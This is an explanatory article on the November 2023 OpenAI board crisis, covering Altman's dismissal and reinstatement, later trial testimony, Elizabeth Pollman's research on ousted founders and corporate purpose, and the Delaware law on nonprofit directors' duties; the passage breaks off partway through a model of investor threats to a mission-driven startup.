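# Elizabeth Pollman on the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis

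## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

On 17 November 2023 the board of the charity that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Elizabeth Pollman's view matters because the crisis centred on a question of corporate law, namely who may dismiss a company's chief executive and for whose benefit. Pollman is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who, according to her biography at ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, writes about corporate governance, corporate purpose and startups.

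### The structure in 2023

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its charitable purpose, which OpenAI calls its mission, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outperform humans, benefits all of humanity. The lab soon needed more money than donors were giving. In *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Allyn (2023) traced the 2023 crisis to events in 2018. Musk left the board that year and stopped funding the lab, just as its leaders were realising how much computing power advanced models would need.

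In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the charity. OpenAI (2019) described it as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees became limited partners and could share in the returns, while the charity, OpenAI, Inc., became the general partner and kept control. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the charity. Everyone who invested or took a job signed papers accepting that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

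Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the capped-profit subsidiary at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

Microsoft became by far the largest backer. It committed about $13 billion, $10 billion of it under an agreement in 2023, and got no seat on the board. The nonprofit board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally", as the governance specialist Karen Brenner told Fortune (2023). (OpenAI replaced this whole arrangement in October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation.)

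### The six directors

Three of the six people on the board in November 2023 worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders with no equity. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

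Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman. Their four votes were a majority of the six-member board, but would not have been in March 2019, when the board had eight members. One of those eight, Shivon Zilis, an executive at several of Musk's companies, had left earlier in 2023.

### From 17 to 22 November

The four directors signed the papers on Thursday 16 November. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), an article in The Verge, describes exhibits from a later trial, including the document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

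On Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired. OpenAI (2023) then announced that, after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it hard for the directors to do their job. They gave no example. The board also removed Brockman as chair and announced that he would stay on as an employee, but he quit in protest.

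Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did, according to an Axios report cited by Fortune. That fits his later court testimony. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella testified that he had not known about the dismissal beforehand and thought a director should have called OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner" first.

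**Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November.** The company told employees that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance", according to another report in Fortune (2023), but this did not explain why the board had dismissed Altman. Meanwhile, Altman was negotiating a return. In the texts that Field quotes, D'Angelo was looking for a board line-up that the other directors would accept, and Altman and Nadella told him that the proposal "doesn't work". Altman complained to Murati that the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back.

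On Sunday the board issued a second statement, calling its decision to remove Altman "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". At about half past two on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied that they were going very badly. The directors wanted to replace Murati as chief executive that same night. They chose Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in four days.

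**Monday 20 November.** By morning, Shear was in charge of OpenAI, and Altman and Brockman were going to Microsoft (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*). Nadella had offered to take any other OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. He testified in 2026 that part of the aim was to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk.

In a letter to the board, the employees threatened to accept that offer and leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. On the Monday, Fortune could report only "hundreds" of signatures. By 24 November, NPR reported that 702 of 770 employees, or 91%, had signed. Field, writing in 2026, put the eventual total at more than 750. Murati's name came first on the letter. Sutskever, who had put his name to the dismissal the previous Thursday, also signed.

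**Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November.** The board relented on Tuesday. Late that evening in California, already Wednesday on the US East Coast, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Brockman also returned, and Murati became chief technology officer again.

Altman and Bret Taylor gave the details in messages to staff a week later. Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter's board, became chair of a provisional board of three, alongside former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep a seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman did not regain his board seat until the following March.

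At that point the public had no proper explanation. Unnamed sources told NPR that Altman and some directors had disagreed over how hastily OpenAI was turning its research into products, and that the directors doubted Altman took the risks seriously enough. This became the popular version of the story, a clash between caution and commerce, though it relied on anonymous sources.

### The WilmerHale review

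The settlement included an independent review. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw it, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released a summary on 8 March 2024 but never published the full report.

According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers concluded that the reason was "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the previous board. They found that the directors' statement of 17 November had given their reasons accurately, and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors and customers. If that is right, NPR's sources were wrong about the main reason for the decision, or at least were describing a quarrel that did not lead to the vote.

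The lawyers were harsher about how the directors handled the dismissal. They found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman answer their concerns. This is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the original statement. The directors had also expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had found that the old board acted in good faith.

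The summary's most quoted finding is that the board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This leaves open whether the board had good grounds to dismiss him, since conduct may justify a dismissal without requiring it. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, went further than the wording and took it to mean that the board should not have fired Altman. Gerut was right that OpenAI left a larger gap by not explaining what caused the loss of trust. The committee that chose what to publish consisted of two directors who owed their seats to Altman's return, which is a reason to read the summary with some care.

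### What the 2026 trial added

Much of the missing account came out in sworn testimony two years later. Musk had sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, claiming they had betrayed the charity's purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Altman's dismissal was a side issue, but Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear that Altman was dishonest, so they sought testimony from the people who had said so in 2023.

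Toner said in recorded testimony that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning Altman's "honesty and candor" and "resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley similarly cited resistance to oversight, lies, and alarm among senior managers. In testimony covered by Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them.

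Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had spent about that long collecting evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the directors' request, he wrote up the evidence in a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. So the haste that WilmerHale criticised was in the last step, after complaints had been building for a long time, even if nobody had put them to Altman in a formal inquiry.

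Sutskever also said he changed sides and signed the employees' letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He confirmed that, while Altman was out, the remaining directors had met with the rival AI company Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

Murati played a much larger part in Altman's dismissal than was apparent in 2023. Toner testified that the concerns Murati and Sutskever brought to the board had materially advanced the directors' own. In a deposition, Murati described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet within days of the dismissal, Murati was working for Altman's return. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, "and she didn't realize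 ...", and complained that Murati never told the staff how much her conversations with the board had counted in the decision.

The testimony also complicates WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the reason, because several of the alleged failures of candour were about safety procedures. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review risky models before release. Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, and that in November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review after Altman told the directors that it did not need one (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman*). Murati testified that Altman had falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

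The two accounts can both be true. A director can object to being misled about a safety review without thinking that the model is dangerous, and Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". But a board that cannot rely on what it is told about safety reviews has a kind of safety problem, however the lawyers classify it. This does not confirm the story about hasty commercialisation that NPR's sources told, but it makes that story seem less like an invention and more like a loose description of a narrower problem.

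Altman disputed the charge, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributing the conflict partly to "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. There was also testimony that the directors had followed bad legal advice, but experts interviewed in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was a more likely explanation.

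On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to choose between these versions. The judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

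## What has Elizabeth Pollman said about the crisis?

Pollman has said almost nothing about the crisis that can be quoted. She discussed it on the Boardroom Governance Podcast, in the episode *Elizabeth Pollman and Yifat Aran*, recorded with Aran, her co-author on a paper about founders who lose the top job. The episode's description lists "the OpenAI governance debacle" among the topics, but "debacle" is the podcast's word, and the description doesn't include either guest's opinion. There seems to be no press interview, talk or article in which Pollman gives a view on the directors' duty to the mission, the influence of Microsoft and the employees, the limits of OpenAI's structure, the 2025 restructuring or the Musk trial.

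*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), a critical analysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic govern themselves, thanks Pollman for comments. It also thanks Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the crisis. The acknowledgment doesn't settle what Pollman thinks, because academics often thank people who disagree with them.

Pollman's scholarship does bear on the crisis. According to *Elizabeth Pollman*, a short biography from the Rotman School of Management, she practised law at Latham & Watkins in Silicon Valley and Los Angeles, handling deals and litigation, before becoming an academic. She taught at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles and moved in January 2020 to the University of Pennsylvania, where she now co-directs the Institute for Law and Economics.

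### Founders who lose the top job

*Ousted* (Aran and Pollman, 2023), the most relevant work, came out in the month of the crisis. It asks why so many founders step down as chief executive when they appear to have enough power to stay. Pollman and her co-author Yifat Aran, a law professor at the University of Haifa, published a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance on 29 November 2023, a week after Altman's return. Its examples include Travis Kalanick of Uber and Adam Neumann of WeWork, but not Altman. They had already presented the paper at academic workshops, so they probably wrote it before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the crisis.

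The puzzle starts with dual-class stock, in which some shares carry more votes than others. A founder with the high-vote shares can own a small part of a company and still win every shareholder vote. By one measure Aran and Pollman cite, about 3% of companies going public in 2004 had this structure. Founder-controlled companies with dual-class stock made up 19% of those going public in 2017–2019. Critics worry that such founders can keep their jobs for life while bearing only a fraction of the cost of their mistakes. Many want sunset provisions, which end the extra votes after a set time or event.

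Aran and Pollman pointed out that many of these founders leave anyway, while still holding their votes. One reason is debt, since a founder who wants cash without giving up votes can borrow against the shares. If the share price then falls, the founder gets poorer, and the lender may demand more collateral or early repayment. At that point resigning can make sense even though nobody has outvoted the founder, because a new chief executive may lift the price, and a founder who has left may find it easier to sell or pledge more shares.

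Founders also face pressures besides money. A scandal may attract regulators, whose investigation adds to the public anger, and employees may also turn against the founder. Aran and Pollman claim that a founder facing enough opposition is often better off leaving than fighting. They use "ousted" to describe someone with strong formal control who chooses to resign under pressure.

Aran and Pollman don't claim that pressure always forces a founder out. Some founders hold on, and Neumann used his control of WeWork to extract a great deal of value as he left. They also concede that it is hard to measure how often such ousters happen. Their cases show that formal control can fail to protect a founder, but a list of founders who left is weak evidence of how often pressure succeeds, because it omits those who faced the same pressure and stayed.

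### Who was ousted at OpenAI?

Aran and Pollman did not apply this argument to OpenAI in their summary, and Altman is an awkward example of it. They distinguish their cases from ordinary ones, in which a board removes a chief executive who lacks control. Altman's dismissal was an ordinary case, because he had only one of six votes on the nonprofit board and no shareholder could overrule the board.

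The directors who dismissed Altman fit the definition better, even though they were not founder-CEOs, because they had formal control and three of the four still gave up their seats under pressure. On this reading, the board was ousted at OpenAI, rather than Altman. This extends Pollman's argument, and she is not on record as saying it.

The pressure must have worked differently, though, because the three outside directors had no equity in OpenAI to lose if its value collapsed. In the dual-class debate, people with many votes and little money at stake are a problem because they lose little from their own bad decisions, but OpenAI had separated voting power from financial stakes on purpose.

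But the directors still cared about the mission, so the employees could pressure them by threatening it. If most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, the charity would have kept formal control of a company with hardly anyone left to do the work. Sutskever said he signed the employees' letter to save the company, which supports this reading. His statement is weaker evidence about the outside directors, since he also worked there. Still, it is hard to see how removing a director's financial interest could have protected the board against this threat.

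Aran and Pollman also observed that an ousting can be temporary. As background, they cite Steve Jobs, whose removal from Apple warned later founders and led many to bargain for extra votes. Altman had no such votes but returned within days. His staff's willingness to leave gave him much of the power that high-vote shares are supposed to give founders.

The end of *Ousted*, which concerns investors, is less comfortable for anyone who wants to protect a mission. Aran and Pollman argued that shareholders can reasonably buy into a company whose founder they cannot outvote. Shareholders can lose only what they invest, may gain many times that, and can spread their money over many companies. The informal pressures that can push out a failing founder also give them some protection.

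Microsoft had made a similar bargain by investing without a board seat, although it was less diversified than the investors Aran and Pollman had in mind, and OpenAI capped its returns. If Microsoft could count on OpenAI's need for money, staff and computing power to restrain the directors, going without a vote was less reckless than it looked. This doesn't show that Nadella reasoned this way. Such pressure can defeat a decision that the people with formal control were entitled to make, which reassures investors but also weakens governance meant to protect the mission.

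### Conflicts that build up as a startup grows

Pollman had been writing about these tensions for years. In her 2019 article "Startup Governance", she set out a framework for conflicts inside startups. The Business Scholarship Podcast's *Elizabeth Pollman on Startup Governance* describes them as "vertical and horizontal" conflicts that can build up over several rounds of funding. In corporate law, a vertical conflict is usually between managers and the people they are supposed to serve, while a horizontal conflict is between groups at the same level, such as two sets of shareholders.

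A young company may begin with one founder who owns everything, so conflicts between owners only become possible once investors join. Aran and Pollman explain in their account of startup finance that venture capitalists often buy preferred stock, which gives them some protection if the company does badly. These investors also tend to provide money in stages, so they can influence a founder by deciding whether to provide the next instalment. Founders and employees usually hold common stock, which lacks that protection. Investors might therefore prefer a modest sale of the company, while founders and employees would rather gamble on a bigger outcome.

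*The Unique Challenges of Governing Startups*, a summary of Pollman's article, stresses that founders, investors, executives and employees commonly have more than one role. A founder may be a shareholder, a director and the chief executive at once, and it may not be obvious which role they are acting in.

OpenAI was not an ordinary venture-backed startup, because a charity controlled it, and applying Pollman's framework to it goes beyond anything she is known to have said. Still, people's roles at OpenAI overlapped heavily. Altman sat on the board that was supposed to supervise him as CEO. Sutskever was a founder, a director and a senior employee, and ended up on both sides of the dispute. Many employees could share in the profits of the capped-profit subsidiary, so those who signed the letter demanding Altman's return were protecting a financial interest as well as their workplace. Their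 stated reasons may still have been sincere, but the letter is hard to read as a neutral verdict on the board.

Microsoft had the most roles, since it was an investor, a commercial partner and, after the dismissal, a would-be employer of the whole staff. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* calls it an "investor-supplier" and attributes Altman's reinstatement to Microsoft and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace.

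In the startups that Pollman studied, funding rounds often change who has formal control. Aran and Pollman note that venture capitalists used to control the board after a few rounds, and that they also commonly negotiate contractual rights over important decisions. At OpenAI, the charity kept formal control while its dependence on Microsoft grew, so Microsoft had a great deal at stake but no vote to protect it.

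This may help explain why the conflict broke out in public. An investor with a board seat would have heard the complaints about Altman before the vote, whereas Nadella had almost no warning. But a seat for Microsoft would have brought investors' interests onto a board that OpenAI's founders had tried to keep free of them. It also would not have guaranteed a quiet settlement, as Kalanick's departure from Uber suggests.

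Pollman returned to the subject in a March 2025 post on startup governance and failure. She observed that the foundational scholarship had focused on venture capitalists and entrepreneurs. A theory limited to those two parties would have left out the charity and the employees at OpenAI.

### A purpose written into the charter

The other strand of Pollman's work concerns what a corporation is for. Pollman and Thompson (2021) called this "the central debate of corporate law" in *Corporate Purpose and Personhood*. The debate is usually about whether companies in general should serve their shareholders or a wider set of people.

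Pollman has also approached corporate purpose through the legal documents of individual companies. "The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause" (2021) examines the charter clause that states a corporation's purpose. In a July 2023 post, Pollman and Dorothy Lund, another corporate law scholar, explained that every corporation has to specify a purpose in its charter. One can therefore ask what a particular company is for without first settling the purpose of corporations in general.

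This is a useful starting point for thinking about OpenAI, although the application is again not Pollman's own. The charity had its own mission, which investors had accepted when they signed up, and the directors could rely on it without first winning the general argument about shareholders.

The word "charter" can be confusing here. Corporate lawyers usually use it to mean the document filed with the state to create a corporation. OpenAI also has a published statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter, which contains the line Fortune quoted during the crisis, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A sentence in that statement does not automatically have the legal force of a clause in the filed document.

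OpenAI's binding mission gave the directors a reason to put humanity's interests ahead of Microsoft's, but they still had to judge whether humanity was better off with Altman in charge. The directors cited the mission when they defended his removal, but someone who thought the dismissal would wreck the organisation could have cited the same mission to argue for his return.

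## To whom did OpenAI's directors owe their duties?

The directors owed their duties to the charity and its purpose, and they owed Microsoft and the other investors little beyond what their contracts required. The law is fairly settled on those points but less clear on how much a charity's board may damage the charity's own business to serve its purpose. No Delaware court seems to have ruled on a case quite like OpenAI's.

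### Care and loyalty without shareholders

OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation with no shareholders. The directors of every Delaware corporation owe it a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the corporation and not for themselves. Where there are shareholders, directors owe these duties "to the corporation and its stockholders", according to *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide.

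Judges seldom ask whether a board's decision was wise. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that the directors were informed and acted in good faith unless a challenger shows otherwise. The law firm Foley & Lardner pointed out in *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024) that Delaware applies largely the same law to nonprofits.

The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation. For eleven years, Fred Kirby was the foundation's only "member", which gave him the power to choose its directors. He secretly made his wife and four children members, and in 1986 they removed his three siblings from the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined them. The attorney general also challenged the foundation's exchange of its shares in a company Fred chaired for shares in American Express.

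The attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which forbids trustees from making almost any deal in which they have a personal interest. The court instead applied corporate law, reasoning that a founder who chooses a corporation over a trust has chosen the more flexible rules. It ruled for Fred because the share swap was fair to the foundation and his secrecy had not harmed it. He may have shown "a lack of brotherly regard", but he owed his duties to the foundation, not to his fellow directors.

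The court also held that people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". They may not do anything that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals or puts the assets at risk. So a charity's board gets the usual deference over how to pursue its purpose, but may not pursue a different one.

A later Delaware Court of Chancery case, *Gassis v. Corkery* (2014), more closely resembles Altman's dismissal. The board of a Sudanese relief charity had removed Bishop Macram Max Gassis, its chairman and public face. The charity had carried his name and raised more than $25 million. The directors said he spent donors' money extravagantly and treated the charity as his own property. The judge held that they owed their duties to the charity's beneficiaries in Sudan, not to the bishop, and that he had not overcome the presumption that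 removing him was a valid business judgment.

OpenAI's directors could have made much the same argument about Altman, who they believed resisted oversight. But the relief charity's board had spent about two years planning for the bishop's departure. It had surveyed donors on whether they would keep giving without him and tested whether fundraising letters did worse without his signature. OpenAI's directors do not appear to have made a similar effort to learn what the staff would do without Altman.

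### What the investors had signed

By 2023 the charity had few operations of its own. After creating the capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" its intellectual property out of the charity, according to a January 2026 order by Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's lawsuit. The charitable purpose would therefore have little practical effect unless it also bound the business.

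Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, explained how the charity controlled the group. The charity acted as general partner through a small company that it owned. That company also managed the operating business, in which Microsoft held a minority stake.

Investors in the operating business signed an agreement stating that it "would be wise" to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play once AGI existed. Similar terms appear in the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a holding company whose members included OpenAI employees. The company's duty to the mission and the principles of the OpenAI Charter came before "any obligation to generate a profit". The company might never make a profit, and it could spend all its cash on research without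 owing the members anything. Members could not sell their stakes without the company's consent.

These agreements gave the OpenAI Charter more legal weight than a published statement of principles would normally have. Delaware gives partnerships and limited liability companies more freedom than ordinary corporations to rewrite fiduciary duties by contract. People who signed the agreements accepted the Charter's principles as terms of their investment.

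Microsoft's investments differed from donations, though, because they came with rights to profits. According to the judge's order, its $1 billion investment in 2019 gave it rights to as much as $20 billion in profits. The cap was $12 billion for the $2 billion it invested in 2021, and $60 billion for the $10 billion agreed in 2023, with the $60 billion cap rising by 20% a year from 2025. Microsoft could reasonably hope for a large profit, but it had no right to make the directors pursue one.

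### The tax reason for keeping control

Tax law gave the charity another reason to stay in charge. A US charity keeps its tax exemption only if it operates for charitable purposes and doesn't serve private interests more than incidentally. When a charity is a partner in a business, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats the partnership's activities as the charity's own. The charity can therefore lose its exemption if the partnership is run for its investors.

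The IRS explained the test in Revenue Ruling 98-15 (1998), using two hypothetical hospital ventures. In the first, the charity kept its exemption because it chose a majority of the venture's board and the governing documents put the charitable purpose ahead of profit. In the second, the charity lost its exemption because a for-profit company chose half the board and nothing bound the venture to put charity first. OpenAI's structure resembled the first venture, since a charity was in control and the contracts included a mission clause. The test is less strict when a charity merely owns shares in an ordinary corporation, because tax law generally treats a corporation as separate from its owners.

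OpenAI's leaders were already looking for another solution before the crisis. In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft. One aim was to end the nonprofit's formal control to "mitigate private benefit risk", a phrase Gonzalez Rogers quoted in her order. The concern was presumably that a charity that controls a very profitable business may look as if it exists to enrich the investors, even if it holds every vote.

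The directors also could not have settled the dispute by giving the charity's property to the investors. As Aprill and colleagues stressed, the existing charitable assets had to remain devoted to charitable purposes, whatever a new board decided.

### The same dismissal in three kinds of company

Suppose a company is worth $80 billion, near the low end of 2023 estimates for OpenAI. Its directors honestly conclude that the chief executive is misleading them about safety. They believe that dismissing him will make AGI safer for the public but reduce the company's value to $10 billion. May they dismiss him?

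Directors of an ordinary corporation must reasonably believe that they are acting in the best interests of the corporation and its "residual claimants", according to Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*. Residual claimants own whatever is left after the debts are paid, and are normally the stockholders. The board could dismiss a chief executive for lying if it believed the company would do better in the long run under someone honest, and a court would probably leave that decision alone. But directors who knowingly gave up $70 billion of the stockholders' money for the good of humanity would breach their duty of loyalty, and the stockholders could also vote them out.

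The board of a public benefit corporation has more discretion. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The directors could probably go ahead if they had seriously weighed the $70 billion loss and still thought the public benefit was greater, but they could not treat the loss as irrelevant.

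A Delaware judge confirmed in July 2026 that this balancing duty makes a practical difference. Under a rule known as *Revlon*, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must usually seek the best price for stockholders. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, the judge refused to apply that rule to a public benefit corporation, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. The case was about a sale, not a dismissal, and Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) quotes the court calling the standard for these directors only "slightly different".

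The balancing duty is also hard for the public to use. Only investors who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce it, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, under the Delaware Code. The people with the right to complain are therefore the ones who lost money. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring plans, objected that directors of a public benefit corporation would have no duty to put the mission above investors. (Since 2025, under a condition that the state attorneys general negotiated, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.)

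A charity's directors may dismiss the chief executive if they believe in good faith that doing so serves the charity's purpose. They should consider the charity's own financial loss, but not the investors'. The board owes investors no loyalty, and they accepted the mission's priority when they invested. The nonprofit owned only about 2% of the operating company, according to figures in a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2023). On those figures, its direct share of a $70 billion loss would be roughly $1.4 billion, plus the lost chance of profits above the investors' caps. That is a lot of money for a charity, but losing a leading AI laboratory would probably matter more to the mission.

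### Could a ruined company serve the mission?

The case for the directors is weakest here. If nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building advanced AI there, under directors who answered to Microsoft's stockholders. An opponent could have argued from *Oberly* that the board, by driving out the staff, had endangered both the charity's goals and its assets.

The strength of that argument depends on how broadly one reads the purpose. OpenAI's 2015 founding documents described research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit, which is hard to do without researchers. OpenAI's later mission is broader, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". On the broader reading, a board could let the company collapse if it thought AGI would then go better for the world. But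 it would need some reason to think the same researchers would do less harm at Microsoft, which is not easy to argue.

On 17 November the directors did not expect to destabilise the company. By 20 November they could see the danger, and their duty to protect the charity's assets gave them a respectable argument for bringing Altman back. The law can thus make it harder for a charity's board to stand firm, because people who can credibly threaten to wreck the charity's business can give its directors a legal reason to back down.

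Directors with good motives can still breach the duty of care by making decisions carelessly. Delaware courts generally look for gross negligence. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), for example, the court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, with very little information about its value.

OpenAI's directors knew more than that, because Sutskever and Murati had brought them evidence. A court might have called the directors' haste negligent but not grossly negligent. Even a finding against them would have meant that they had served the charity carelessly, not that they should have been serving Microsoft.

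### Who could sue

The OpenAI Charter's duty to humanity is weak because humanity can't sue to enforce it. The attorney general acts for a charity's beneficiaries. In *Oberly*, Delaware's attorney general complained that this left beneficiaries dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The Delaware Supreme Court replied that state law clearly makes the attorney general responsible for representing them. It added that an attorney general who doesn't challenge a deal in which directors have a personal interest has in effect approved it.

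An attorney general can ask a court to undo an unfair deal, or to appoint independent directors, as Delaware's did in *Oberly*. California's attorney general also had authority, since OpenAI is based there, and could seek to dissolve a nonprofit that failed to carry out its purposes. The consumer group Public Citizen cited that power when it urged an investigation into whether the business had taken control of the charity. Neither attorney general is known to have gone to court over Altman's dismissal. Aprill and colleagues had warned that regulators with depleted budgets would find it hard to intervene effectively.

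A few other people can sue. *Oberly* lets directors who have lost their seats challenge the decision, so Altman could have tried. But a judge would have looked for harm to the charity or personal gain by the directors who voted against him, and unfairness to Altman would not have been enough.

Donors may have a claim in California. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled before the trial that a donor can sue to enforce a charitable trust. She left for trial the question of whether he had attached specific conditions to his gifts. The verdict that he sued too late did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity, as Michigan Public noted. His complaint was about OpenAI's turn to profit, not about who should run it.

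The investors had the least legal recourse. They could have sued if OpenAI had broken a specific promise in their contracts, but those contracts contained no promise to maximise profit. Some investors took legal advice during the crisis. Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Reuters that they would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue, because the law gives companies wide latitude to make decisions that backfire. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut said in the same report, which Carrier Management republished, that nobody was exactly "in the seat of an injured investor". He thought the employees had more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists who had helped to fund the company.

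## Why did the board's decision not last, and what has been tried since?

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But for the dismissal to last, they needed the staff to keep working and Microsoft to keep supporting the company, and neither was obliged to.

### What each side could withhold

OpenAI's employees could refuse to work, and few other people could have done their jobs. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that skilled AI developers could easily find other work, so they would have lost little pay by walking out.

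Altman's dismissal could have cost OpenAI's employees a lot of money, because they had been hoping to sell some of their shares to outside investors. After the dismissal, investors began pulling out and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. Employees did eventually sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital, in a deal that closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. (The chapter gives this increase as nearly 300%, but it is about 176%.) Ignoring dilution, a holding worth $1 million at the old price was worth about $2.8 million at the new one. A job at Microsoft would have protected an employee's salary, but the shares were only worth selling if OpenAI survived. That may be one reason the staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned, rather than leaving immediately.

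Microsoft could withhold computing power from OpenAI. A substantial part of its investment apparently consisted of cloud computing credits, and Altman had said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". Microsoft doesn't seem to have threatened this. It publicly reaffirmed the partnership on the day the board dismissed Altman, while privately pressing for his return.

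Microsoft's job offer probably mattered more. Without it, the employees would have had to scatter among rivals or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company. Microsoft could hire all of them at once and give them computing power. Its existing licences might also have covered some of the technology they had built at OpenAI, leaving them less to rebuild. OpenAI had promised that licences to AGI would benefit the nonprofit and humanity rather than investors, but nobody had declared its 2023 models to be AGI.

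Microsoft had its own reasons to prefer a settlement. Its share price fell on the news, and a mass move of OpenAI employees to Microsoft would have severely damaged a company in which it had a huge stake.

The board had only legal authority. It could appoint chief executives, refuse to resign and keep control of OpenAI's models and code, but it couldn't make anyone work on them.

### Hold firm or yield?

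Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission", according to press reports cited in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026).

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), an article about companies that give control to people with a public mission, gives a simple model. Suppose a startup's product has a net value to society of V, which may be negative, and a safety feature would add 10. An investor threatens to shut the startup down unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. Without the threat, a board that cared only about society would add the feature and release the product whenever V + 10 was above zero. Under the threat, it has to choose between releasing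 the product without the feature, which is worth V, and letting the startup shut down, which is worth 0.

- If V is −15, the threat makes no difference, because the product would be harmful even with the feature.
- If V is −5, the board lets the startup close, and society loses a product that would have been worth 5.
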